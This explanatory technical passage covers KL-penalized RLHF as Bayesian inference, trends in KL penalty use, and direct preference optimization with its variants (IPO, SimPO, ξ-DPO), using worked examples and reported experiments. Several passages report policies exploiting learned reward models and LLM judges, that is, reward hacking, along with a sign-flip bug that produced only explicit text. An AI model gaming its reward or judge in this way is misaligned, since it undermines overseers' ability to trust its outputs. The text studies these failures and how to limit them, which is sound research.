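A coding error showed how much the penalty matters for fluency. It reversed the sign of the reward, but the model was still penalized for drifting from the reference, so the optimal policy was proportional to π_ref exp(−r/β). Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so while the researchers slept, the model soon began to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent English.

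### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' theorem. The reference is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood and the soft-optimal policy is the posterior. They set β to 1 and assume that rewards are never positive, so that exp(r) is a probability, and they imagine a test that a response passes with that probability. By Bayes' theorem, the distribution of responses that pass is π_ref exp(r)/Z. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version of the derivation for any β.

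The four-response example can be worked through by counting. Subtracting ln 9 from every reward leaves the optimum unchanged and makes the rewards 0 for bb and −ln 9 for the others. So bb always passes the test, and the others pass one time in nine. In 72 draws from the reference, the expected numbers are:

| Response | Drawn from the reference | Pass the test | Share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
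| aa | 36 | 4 | 0.25 |
| ab | 18 | 2 | 0.125 |
| ba | 9 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| bb | 9 | 9 | 0.5625 |

The last column is the soft-optimal policy, obtained without any training. Korbak and colleagues use this to separate choosing the target distribution from approximating it. One way to approximate the target π* is to filter samples. Another is to train a network π with a KL penalty, which is called variational inference and minimizes KL(π ‖ π*). A bad result can therefore come from a reward that doesn't capture what people want or from a network that is still far from the target.

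In this reading, β sets the strength of the evidence. Halving β squares the likelihood, as if each response had to pass the same test twice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a very weak penalty as treating the evidence as absolute truth and a strong one as making a modest update. The log-ratio is the logarithm of posterior over prior, so it measures how much the evidence raised or lowered each response's log-probability.

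Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning. Without the penalty, the best policy always produces the highest-scoring text, even if the reward is perfect. A related method that minimizes a divergence without maximizing a reward works about as well, so they credit the divergence for the success of RLHF. But their description and the usual one have the same objective and optimum, so choosing between them is largely a matter of convenience. The "evidence" is also a modeling choice, since nobody observes a response passing the test. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view gives little help in choosing settings such as β.

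They say their view doesn't yet explain why reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in 2022 experiments by Yuntao Bai and colleagues. But the formula for the soft-optimal policy predicts this in a simple case. If rewards under the reference follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the KL penalty has weight β, the soft-optimal policy raises the average reward by s²/β and has a KL divergence of s²/(2β²) from the reference. The gain is therefore s√(2 KL).

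### A uniform prior and a pretrained one

With an entropy bonus and no reference, the prior is uniform. This table shows the four-response example under both priors. The average reward and the KL divergence are for the original reference, which represents the pretrained model.

| β | bb, pretrained prior | aa, pretrained prior | Average reward | KL divergence | bb, uniform prior | aa, uniform prior |
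|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.659 | 0.106 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.563 | 0.25 | 1.236 | 0.543 | 0.75 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.920 | 0.045 | 2.022 | 1.647 | 0.964 | 0.012 |
| Near zero | 1 | 0 | 2.197 | 2.079 | 1 | 0 |

Under the uniform prior, bb is the most likely response at every β. Under the pretrained prior, aa remains the most likely until β falls below about 1.58, even though its reward is zero. A model's most likely response is therefore poor evidence of which response has the highest reward.

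Each additional nat of divergence adds less reward as β falls. Lowering β from 2 to 1 adds about 1.3 units of reward per nat, and lowering it from 1 to 0.5 adds about 0.7. At any given β, a small further increase in divergence adds β units of reward per nat.

The two priors give similar results here because there are only four responses. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are about 10^113 sequences of 24 tokens, and a uniform prior gives each the same probability, whether fluent or random. If 20 tokens would continue the text sensibly at each step, about 10^31 of those sequences are fluent, or one in 10^82. For the policy to write fluently even half the time, fluent text would need a reward about 188β higher than garbled text. At β = 0.1, that is nearly 19 standard deviations of the learned reward.

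A pretrained model already makes fluent text far more likely than garbled text. Suppose it gives each token of a fluent 24-token text a probability of 1/20, and each token of a garbled text of the same length a probability of one in a million. The fluent text is then about 10^113 times as likely, and at β = 0.1 the garbled text would need a reward about 26 points higher to become equally likely after fine-tuning. The reward therefore only has to distinguish between texts that are already fluent.

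Ziegler and colleagues also tried the uniform version, replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. The policy still wrote gibberish, which was more varied but got the same classifier score. These samples come from one small model trained on a reward that ignored fluency, but human labels of the kind they collected might not have helped much. In the simplest pipeline, all four responses in each comparison came from the reference model, so the reward model's training data contained little evidence about garbled text. Adding β log π_ref to the reward would supply the missing preference, but it would also reintroduce the reference model.

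The taxi model did not need a pretrained prior because a road network has only a few possible turns at each junction and Ziebart and colleagues had already excluded unreasonable routes.

### Responses the reference rules out

Evidence cannot raise a prior probability of zero. If the reference model in the example never produced bb, bb could never pass the test, however high its reward.

Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, because the function that produces their token probabilities gives every token a positive value. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small. In practice, such a probability works much like a zero, because a policy-gradient algorithm learns only from responses that the policy generates. In the 910 small-scale runs of *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), the number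 of successful groups of samples predicted learning better than the number of problems and attempts did.

Image generators give a rough idea of how restrictive this limit is. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version trained by reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty. Each model had 32 tries at each of 398 prompts, and 128 tries at each of the 156 prompts that proved hard for either one. The trained model solved 20 prompts that the original didn't, and the original solved 3 that the trained model didn't. With 1,024 tries, the original solved half of the 20, so training mostly made rare successes common. The other ten prompts don't show that the trained model produced images outside the original's support, because a model that succeeds once in 100,000 tries would usually fail all 1,024.

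### Trained models and the optimum

The formula describes the policy that training would reach if it ran to completion and the network could represent that policy. Real runs stop earlier. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* gives 0.04 as a common value of β in reasoning training. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimum at that β multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(25), about 7 × 10^10. A model that solved a problem once in a million tries would then solve it almost every time. In practice, after a few hundred training steps, models still get many easier problems wrong.

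Stopping training early distorts the inferred reward. Suppose training on the four responses with β = 1 stops when the probability of bb has reached 0.3, with the other responses still in the same proportion to one another. The difference between the log-ratios of bb and aa is then ln 3, half of the true reward gap of ln 9. Someone who knew β and assumed that training had finished would underestimate how much better bb is than aa.

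The penalty in the code may also differ from the one in the formula. GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, scores several responses to the same prompt against each other and, in its original form, adds a separate penalty at each token. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that this omits part of the correct gradient, because a token also affects how far later tokens will drift. The soft Q-value subtracts the penalties on those later tokens. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares ways of estimating the KL term and finds that some bias the gradient. In its experiments, a four-billion-parameter model trained to predict the inputs and outputs of code, with fresh samples at each step, performed best with no KL term.

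### How common the penalty is now

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated with newer work, says that most papers include a KL penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) say in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that recent work has generally removed it, but they are referring only to training with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to, say, a math problem. Lambert also says, in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, that this kind of training has "different best practices" for regularization.

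Some recent papers on reasoning models omit the KL penalty. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) and *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) follow DAPO, a variant of GRPO without the penalty. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) omits it for models of up to 32 billion parameters. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits it because there was no room in GPU memory for the second model it requires. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) omits it because it would have obscured the changes to the network's weights that the paper studies.

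Other papers keep the penalty. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to review scientific papers, gives it a weight of 0.1, and *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 0.01 or 0.02. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) also penalizes departures from a fixed reference. Ackermann and colleagues report that, among developers of large models, the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams dropped the penalty and the Kimi team kept it for stability.

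This evidence is incomplete, but the penalty seems to remain standard with learned reward models, and omitting it is at least very common with verifiable rewards. Experiments by Ackermann and colleagues suggest why. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with three kinds of reward and tuned the strength of the penalty. The first two rows of the table below show win rates against reference answers, and the others show accuracy on grade-school math problems.

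| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| Learned reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| Rule-based check | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule-based check | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

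The penalty helped when the policy could exploit flaws in the reward, with the largest gain in the last row. It hurt or made little difference when a rule checked the answer. A different method, which penalizes large gradients and uses no reference model, did better in every row than training with or without the drift penalty.

The penalty doesn't always prevent such exploitation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 on an eight-billion-parameter model, and the policy exploited the judge to a similar degree at every weight, according to a stronger judge. *Conditioning Predictive Models* cites a similar earlier result by Leo Gao and colleagues, in which an explicit penalty produced a higher learned reward than early stopping at the same divergence, but not a higher true reward.

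The penalty can also help when rewards are verifiable. In *APO* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, training without the penalty improved reasoning faster at first, but reasoning later declined and general abilities suffered. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), small models trained with GRPO collapsed without the penalty when the only reward came at the end. The reference policy in that experiment was the recent copy that had generated the data, a choice Zhang also makes.

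Some developers keep the penalty but change the reference during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy, because the penalty from a fixed reference eventually outweighs the reward and stalls progress. This seems to be less common than keeping a fixed reference or dropping the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues show that the optimum after i rounds is the optimum of a single run with β/i, because each round multiplies the reference by another factor of exp(r/β). In the example, one round with β = 2 raises the probability of bb to 0.3, and a second round raises it to 0.5625, the same as a single round with β = 1.

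The equivalence holds only for optimal policies. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets raised a one-billion-parameter model's win rate on Reddit summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, and that no fixed β did as well. They attribute the difference to the path that training takes.

Resets also make it harder to infer a reward. The log-ratio to the latest reference covers only the last round, while the log-ratio to the original model covers all rounds and must be multiplied by β/i. For a run without a penalty, the log-ratios still show which responses became more likely, but the formula has no multiplier to convert them into rewards.

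## Direct preference optimization

A fine-tuned model's log-ratios, multiplied by β, give the reward only if training reached the optimum. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns this relation into a training method. DPO treats the policy as already soft-optimal for some reward and adjusts it so that this reward fits people's comparisons. Unlike RLHF, it needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.

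### From the formula to a loss

Solving the soft-optimal formula for the reward gave r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). For real text, nobody can compute the last term. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels. Write y_w for the response that the labeler preferred and y_l for the other one. Then

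P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( β log(π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

DPO puts a trainable network π_θ in the place of π*, where θ stands for the network's weights, and minimizes the negative log-probability of the judgments people made:

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l) ) ], where r̂(x,y) = β log( π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) )

E is the average over the comparisons in the dataset, and r̂ is the implicit reward. This is the usual loss for training a reward model, with r̂ in place of the reward model's score.

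In the four-response example with β = 1, the soft-optimal policy gives bb a log-ratio of ln(0.5625/0.125) = ln 4.5 and aa a log-ratio of ln(0.25/0.5) = −ln 2. The difference is ln 9, so the predicted probability that people prefer bb to aa is 0.9, the same as under the true rewards. Each implicit reward is lower than the true reward by β log Z = ln 2.

Ideally, the reference model writes two responses to each prompt, people choose the one they prefer, and the policy is trained on those choices. But Rafailov and colleagues mostly reused public datasets. When the model that wrote the responses was unavailable, they made a reference model by fine-tuning another model on the preferred responses. The method also extends to rankings of several responses, because Z cancels in that case too.

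### What each comparison does to the policy

The gradient of the loss is

∇L(θ) = −β E[ σ( r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w) ) ( ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ) ]

A gradient descent step pushes the preferred response's log-probability up and the other's down. The weight σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)) is the probability, under the implicit reward, that y_l is preferred to y_w. It is close to zero when the implicit reward already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, and close to one when it ranks the pair incorrectly by a wide margin.

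Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate. The example shows why. People prefer bb to aa nine times in ten, so without the weight the pushes toward bb would outnumber the pushes toward aa by nine to one forever. With the weight, the pushes balance at the right point:

| Implicit reward of bb minus aa | Predicted preference for bb | Push toward bb | Push toward aa | Net push |
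|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.4 |
| ln 3 | 0.75 | 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 | 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 | 0.15 |
| ln 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0 |
| ln 27 | 0.964 | 0.9 × 0.036 = 0.032 | 0.1 × 0.964 = 0.096 | −0.064 |

The net push equals the observed share of judgments for bb minus the predicted share. The gradient for the taxi routes had the same form, observed counts minus expected counts.

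The comparisons determine the gap in implicit reward, which is β times the gap in log-ratios. With β = 0.5, the log-ratios would have to differ by 2 ln 9 to predict the same preference probability of 0.9, and the probability of bb would be 0.92 instead of 0.5625. The same reward therefore fits the data whatever the value of β, and β sets how far the policy must move from the reference to represent that reward.

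### Why the parameterization loses nothing

The policy's probabilities must add up to one, which limits the values the log-ratios can take. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can still represent every reward function up to a term that depends only on the prompt, and such a term changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy.

We call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, so that r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x). Because f(x) is constant for any one prompt, it cancels from the preferences, and Z(x) absorbs it in the soft-optimal policy. Equivalent rewards therefore give the same preferences and the same policy.

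If the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, each set of equivalent rewards contains exactly one of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π. Subtracting β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt, from any reward in the set gives this one. By the solved formula, it equals β log(π*/π_ref).

There is only one such reward. If r and r + f both have this form, for policies π and π′, then π′(y|x) = π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β). Summing both sides over all responses gives 1 = exp(f(x)/β), so f(x) = 0 and the two rewards are the same.

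Among equivalent rewards, DPO always selects the one whose partition function is one. In the example, this reward is −ln 2 for aa, ab and ba, and ln 4.5 for bb. Its partition function is the average of its exponential under the reference, which is 0.875 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 4.5 = 1.

Implicit rewards from even a perfectly trained DPO model can't be used to compare answers to different prompts. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable policy exists, not that a particular network can represent it or that the available comparisons are enough to find it.

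### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to six billion parameters. In the first, GPT-2 large continued movie reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier made the comparisons, so the researchers knew the true reward. They did 22 training runs with various methods and settings, and measured reward and KL divergence every 100 steps. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, higher even than a version of PPO that trained directly on the true reward. The soft-optimal policy for the true reward has the highest reward possible at its divergence, so that version of PPO must have fallen well short of that optimum. Ziegler and colleagues had seen a similar shortfall in 2019.

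The second task was to summarize Reddit posts with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared the summaries with ones written by people. Rafailov and colleagues also tested the DPO and PPO models on news articles, which neither had been trained on. The sampling temperature in the table controls how random the output is and is unrelated to β.

| Test | DPO win rate | PPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
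| Reddit posts, sampling temperature 0 | 61% | 57% |
| News articles, sampling temperature 0 | 36% | 26% |
| News articles, sampling temperature 0.25 | 31% | 23% |

When people compared Reddit summaries from DPO and PPO, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when its prompt also asked about conciseness, but only 47% of the time with a simpler prompt. DPO's lead on these summaries is therefore small enough for the wording of the judge's prompt to reverse it. However, DPO was much more robust to high sampling temperatures, at which PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J.

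For dialogue, the researchers trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia-2.8B on 170,000 conversations from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. According to GPT-4, DPO's responses were better than those people had preferred in the dataset, and at least as good as the best of 128 samples from the reference model, as chosen by a learned reward model. The researchers had no useful comparison with PPO because the public PPO model they tried did no better than Pythia did before this training. Only the summarization task compared DPO with a working RLHF pipeline on human preferences.

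### Near-certain preferences

In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward fits the preference data as well as possible. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) shows that this optimum can be bad.

"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" analyzes objectives that keep the KL penalty but replace the reward with a function of the probability q that one response beats another. DPO and RLHF both correspond to the log-odds, log(q/(1−q)), which grow without limit as q approaches 1. Raising a win probability from 90% to 99% therefore counts for as much as raising it from 50% to about 92%. If people always prefer response b to response a, no finite reward gap is large enough to represent that preference, and the optimal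 policy never produces a, whatever the weight β on the KL penalty.

Small samples make this common. If people prefer one response 80% of the time, it has a 51% chance of winning all three of three comparisons. If a pair has only one label, the observed preference is always 0% or 100%. Training a network on many pairs at once helps because it can't fit each one separately. Stopping training early also helps.

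Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that reward models in practice underfit such data, contrary to the theory, so their scores stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. This gives RLHF some protection that DPO lacks, because DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimum, not during training.

As an alternative, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which uses the win probability itself as the reward. This reward can't exceed 1, so the penalty always matters. The IPO loss for one comparison is

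( log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2β) )²

If β = 1 and bb wins every comparison with aa, the gap between their log-ratios stops growing at 0.5, while under DPO it would grow indefinitely. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) draws the same contrast between the two losses.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticizes IPO for setting the same target for every pair, which exaggerates small differences in quality and understates large ones. The criticism is fair for pairs with a single label, but when labels conflict, IPO fits the average of their targets. If response b beats response a nine times in ten and the data contain no other comparisons, the gap between their log-ratios is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4. This equals the difference between their average win probabilities, whereas DPO would give the Bradley-Terry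 reward gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. Interpreting a model's log-ratios therefore requires knowing which loss produced them, as well as β and the reference model.

### Responses that nobody compared

A preference dataset covers a tiny fraction of the possible responses, and the DPO loss depends only on the responses it contains. Suppose that the data for the example compare bb with aa and nothing else. The soft-optimal policy then has the same DPO loss as a much worse one:

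| | Reference | Soft-optimal policy | Another policy with the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of aa | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Probability of ab | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.58 |
| Probability of ba | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.29 |
| Probability of bb | 0.125 | 0.5625 | 0.09 |
| Log-ratio of bb minus log-ratio of aa | 0 | ln 9 | ln 9 |
| Average reward minus penalty | 0.275 | 0.693 | −0.404 |

The last policy predicts people's choices between bb and aa perfectly, but it generates ab or ba 87% of the time. Real DPO runs can likewise lower the probability of both responses in a pair. RLHF measures the penalty on the policy's own samples, so drifting toward ab and ba would increase the penalty.

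*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) expresses this difference as a theorem about coverage. The data cover a policy if the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) stays below some bound for every response. DPO is guaranteed to find the optimal policy only if the data cover all policies. RLHF needs coverage only of policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference. This condition is weaker, but the bound for those policies can still be very large.

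A DPO policy can have an infinite KL divergence from the reference, because it can give probability to responses that the reference never produces. In RLHF, the optimal policy's divergence is finite when the learned rewards are bounded. That policy scores at least as well as the reference on the KL-regularized objective, so β times its divergence can't exceed the range of the rewards.

Song and colleagues also test a hybrid, HyPO, which adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss. It estimates the penalty from fresh samples from the policy, which need no labels. On Reddit summarization, HyPO had a higher win rate and a lower divergence than DPO, and it also did better on general chat benchmarks.

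### Why two-stage training can still win

RLHF's advantage is also puzzling because a reward model trained on a set of comparisons can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, and scoring new samples with it adds none. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any amount of data and any coverage, DPO and RLHF give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same rewards and the optimization is exact.

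This result is compatible with the one about coverage. Suppose the reward model gave ab and ba high scores, matching the log-ratios of the bad policy in the table. These scores would fit the comparisons of bb with aa just as well, and reinforcement learning would then produce the bad policy. Two-stage training does better only if the reward model scores unseen responses better than a DPO policy implicitly does.

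In experiments, two-stage training outperformed offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both methods so that any difference would not be due to the optimizer. The offline version trained on human comparisons. The online version sampled 25 summaries for each prompt, scored them with a reward model trained on the same human comparisons, and used the best and worst as a new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the amount of data changed. A round of online training also improved models that had already finished offline DPO.

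This reverses the 2023 summarization results, in which DPO beat PPO. The two comparisons differ, however, because the 2023 experiment changed both the optimizer and the source of the training pairs.

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap:

- *Better regularization.* Both versions used the same regularizer, and the gap remained.
- *Easier optimization.* If extra samples made the search easier, more prompts should have helped. Nearly tripling the training set barely changed the win rate.
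- *More varied data for the reward model.* Online training still improved a DPO model when all the comparisons came from a single policy.
- *Better generalization.* Ordinary reward models did judge new responses better than DPO's implicit rewards. But they were also more accurate on held-out comparisons like the ones in training, so this explanation leaves open why they learned more from the same data.

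They favor the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so learning a good reward model takes fewer comparisons than learning a good policy. Two-stage training searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, while DPO searches all policies. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size, which supports this explanation.

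The explanation also predicts that the gap should close when judging is as hard as writing, and Swamy and colleagues tested this. For two-word summaries, online training added about one percentage point at most. It also added nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary. A judge that could compute this score would have to know the human summary, so it could also write it.

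These predictions were successful, but the two-word test doesn't separate this explanation from the coverage explanation. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so a dataset of the same size covers them much better. Swamy and colleagues say that the other factors are hard to rule out completely.

### Losses without a reference model

DPO needs the reference model's probability for every response in the data. Some related losses do without it. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe two early ones, SLiC-HF and RRHF, which compare the policy's own log-probabilities for better and worse responses. The best-known later one is *SimPO* (2024), short for simple preference optimization, with the loss

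L(θ) = −E[ log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ ) ]

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a positive margin. Saving memory is one attraction, although *SimPO* notes that DPO could use as little memory if programmers ran the reference model separately beforehand.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive the core of this loss by repeating the DPO derivation with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. The reward becomes β log π*(y|x) + β log Z(x), and Z cancels as before. Dropping the reference is therefore equivalent to making the prior uniform. Ignoring length and margin, perfect training on enough comparisons in the example would give bb a probability of 0.75, compared with 0.5625 under DPO. Both policies predict a 0.9 preference for bb over aa, so they fit the preference data equally well.

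The two losses also make different predictions before training, when the policy is still the pretrained model. DPO predicts that people are indifferent between bb and aa. The reference-free loss computes reward from the pretrained model's own probabilities, 0.125 for bb and 0.5 for aa, so it predicts that people prefer bb only 20% of the time, and training has to undo this first.

SimPO divides a response's log-probability by its length as a practical fix, which doesn't follow from the derivation. The log-probability is a sum over tokens, so it falls as the response gets longer. A 50-token response averaging −1 per token has a total of −50, while a 100-token response with a better average of −0.9 has a total of −90. DPO removes most of this effect by subtracting the reference's log-probability, whereas SimPO compares the averages. Under a uniform prior, SimPO's policy is still soft-optimal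 for the reward β log π, which is SimPO's score multiplied by the response's length. The reward that explains the policy therefore differs from the score SimPO uses to model people's choices.

Çağatan and Akgün describe the margin γ as a fixed substitute for the reference's contribution to the DPO loss, which is β times the log of π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x). In the example with β = 1, this term equals −ln 4 when bb beats aa and ln 4 when aa beats bb, so no constant can match both. Çağatan and Akgün found that the log of the reference ratio stayed within a narrow range during DPO training, but they measured averages over batches, which can hide large differences between pairs. A positive margin also requires extra separation whichever response wins, so the predicted probabilities of the two possible judgments add up to less than one and the loss no longer fits a Bradley-Terry model.

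Ziegler and colleagues' policy wrote gibberish when they used a uniform prior, so SimPO's success needs explaining. Çağatan and Akgün tested the entropy bonus in online training on Reddit summaries, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At a learning rate where the KL penalty worked well, models of every size exploited the reward model when trained with an entropy bonus. At lower rates, the smallest model improved about as much with the bonus as without it. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never improved on its starting point. Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting only once, but the failures were large.

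They suggest that SimPO avoids these failures because it trains on a fixed set of responses and has a target margin. Those responses are mostly fluent text, and training stops long before the policy could approach the optimum for a uniform prior. Although the loss omits the pretrained model, training starts from it, so it still acts as a prior in practice.

SimPO's two settings are hard to choose. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, lowered γ from 6 to 1 on data where the paired responses were close in quality, and the win rate rose from 3% to 49%. On data with larger differences, the same change lowered it slightly. Their replacement uses the average log-probabilities per token, a_w for the preferred response and a_l for the other, and computes the ratio

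(a_w − a_l) / |a_w + a_l|

For example, averages of −0.8 and −1.2 give a ratio of 0.2. The ratio always lies between −1 and 1. Multiplying both averages by β would not change it, so β drops out. The loss is the squared shortfall of this ratio from a target ξ, and pairs already past the target contribute almost nothing. Fan and colleagues set ξ at the 95th or the 99.9th percentile of the ratios the starting model gives the training pairs, depending on how the dataset was made. Because the loss has no β, it provides no multiplier for converting the trained model's log-probabilities into Bradley-Terry rewards.

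Fan and colleagues compare the methods on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against its own. Each cell lists the length-corrected win rate first, then the uncorrected win rate.

| Model | Before training | DPO | IPO | SimPO | ξ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.0 / 23.6 | 40.2 / 38.1 | 35.9 / 34.4 | 43.8 / 38.0 | 47.1 / 39.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, pairs chosen by a stronger reward model | 24.0 / 23.6 | 51.9 / 50.8 | 40.6 / 39.6 | 55.6 / 49.6 | 57.5 / 50.5 |
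| Mistral 7B | 19.0 / 15.4 | 20.3 / 17.9 | 22.3 / 18.6 | 30.2 / 32.1 | 33.2 / 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.7 / 36.5 | 70.4 / 66.9 | 62.6 / 58.4 | 72.4 / 65.0 | 75.4 / 67.5 |

SimPO leads DPO in all four rows with the length correction. Without the correction, it is clearly ahead only for Mistral and slightly behind in the other three, so much of its advantage on this benchmark comes from writing shorter answers of similar quality. IPO does worse than DPO in every row except Mistral's, so its protection against overfitting brought no general benefit here.

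## Direct preference optimization read token by token

The original derivation of DPO treats a whole response as one action, but a language model chooses each token separately, and PPO estimates a value at every token. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues rederive DPO with tokens as the actions. The loss is the same, but the new derivation gives a meaning to the log-ratio of a single token.

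### The same loss from token rewards

Suppose that each token earns a reward r(s, token), where s is the text so far, and that people judge a response by the sum of its token rewards. The soft Q-value then satisfies the soft Bellman equation, which links each step to the next:

Q(s, token) = r(s, token) + V(s′)

The new state s′ is the old text with the token added, and V is zero once the response has ended. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a known reward and solves this equation for Q. Rafailov and colleagues solve it for the reward instead:

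r(s, token) = Q(s, token) − V(s′)

For the soft-optimal policy, Q(s, token) equals V(s) plus β times the token's log-ratio. Substituting this gives

r(s, token) = β log( π*(token|s) / π_ref(token|s) ) + V(s) − V(s′)

Now add up the rewards over the whole response. The value subtracted at one token comes back with a plus sign at the next, so the values telescope and only the first one survives:

Σ r(s, token) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + V(x)

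The soft value of the prompt, V(x), is β log Z(x). It is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model and leaves exactly the DPO loss.

In the four-response example with β = 1, the log-ratios along bb are 0.916 and 0.588. Adding their sum to V(x) = 0.693 gives the true reward, 2.197.

The soft values cancel only if both responses start from the same prompt and are complete. Comparing unfinished responses would leave a soft value for each one's last state. Transitions must also be deterministic, because each random transition would add the difference between the next state's soft value and its expected value to the sum.

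### Inverse soft Q-learning

Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards and soft Q-functions for text correspond one to one. A single subtraction gives the reward from Q, as above, but computing Q from the reward requires working backward from the ends of all possible responses.

Two different rewards can't lead to the same Q-function. Working backward from the ends of the sequences, we reach a first token where the rewards differ. The rewards agree on everything after it, so V(s′) is the same for both, and the Q-values at that token must differ. This argument requires that the process never return to an earlier state, which is true of text because every token makes it longer.

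The inversion predates DPO. Divyansh Garg and colleagues used it in 2021 to learn from demonstrations, calling their method inverse soft Q-learning, and Joey Hejna and Dorsa Sadigh then applied it to preferences. Both methods needed a discount factor below one and kept a reinforcement learning loop. DPO needs neither, but like them it derives the reward from a Q-function. It adjusts the Q-function until the implied reward fits people's comparisons, whereas ordinary soft Q-learning fits a Q-function to a given reward.

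A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, then exponentiates and normalizes these scores into probabilities. The logits multiplied by β can serve as Q-values in the paper's version of the Q-function, which adds β log π_ref.

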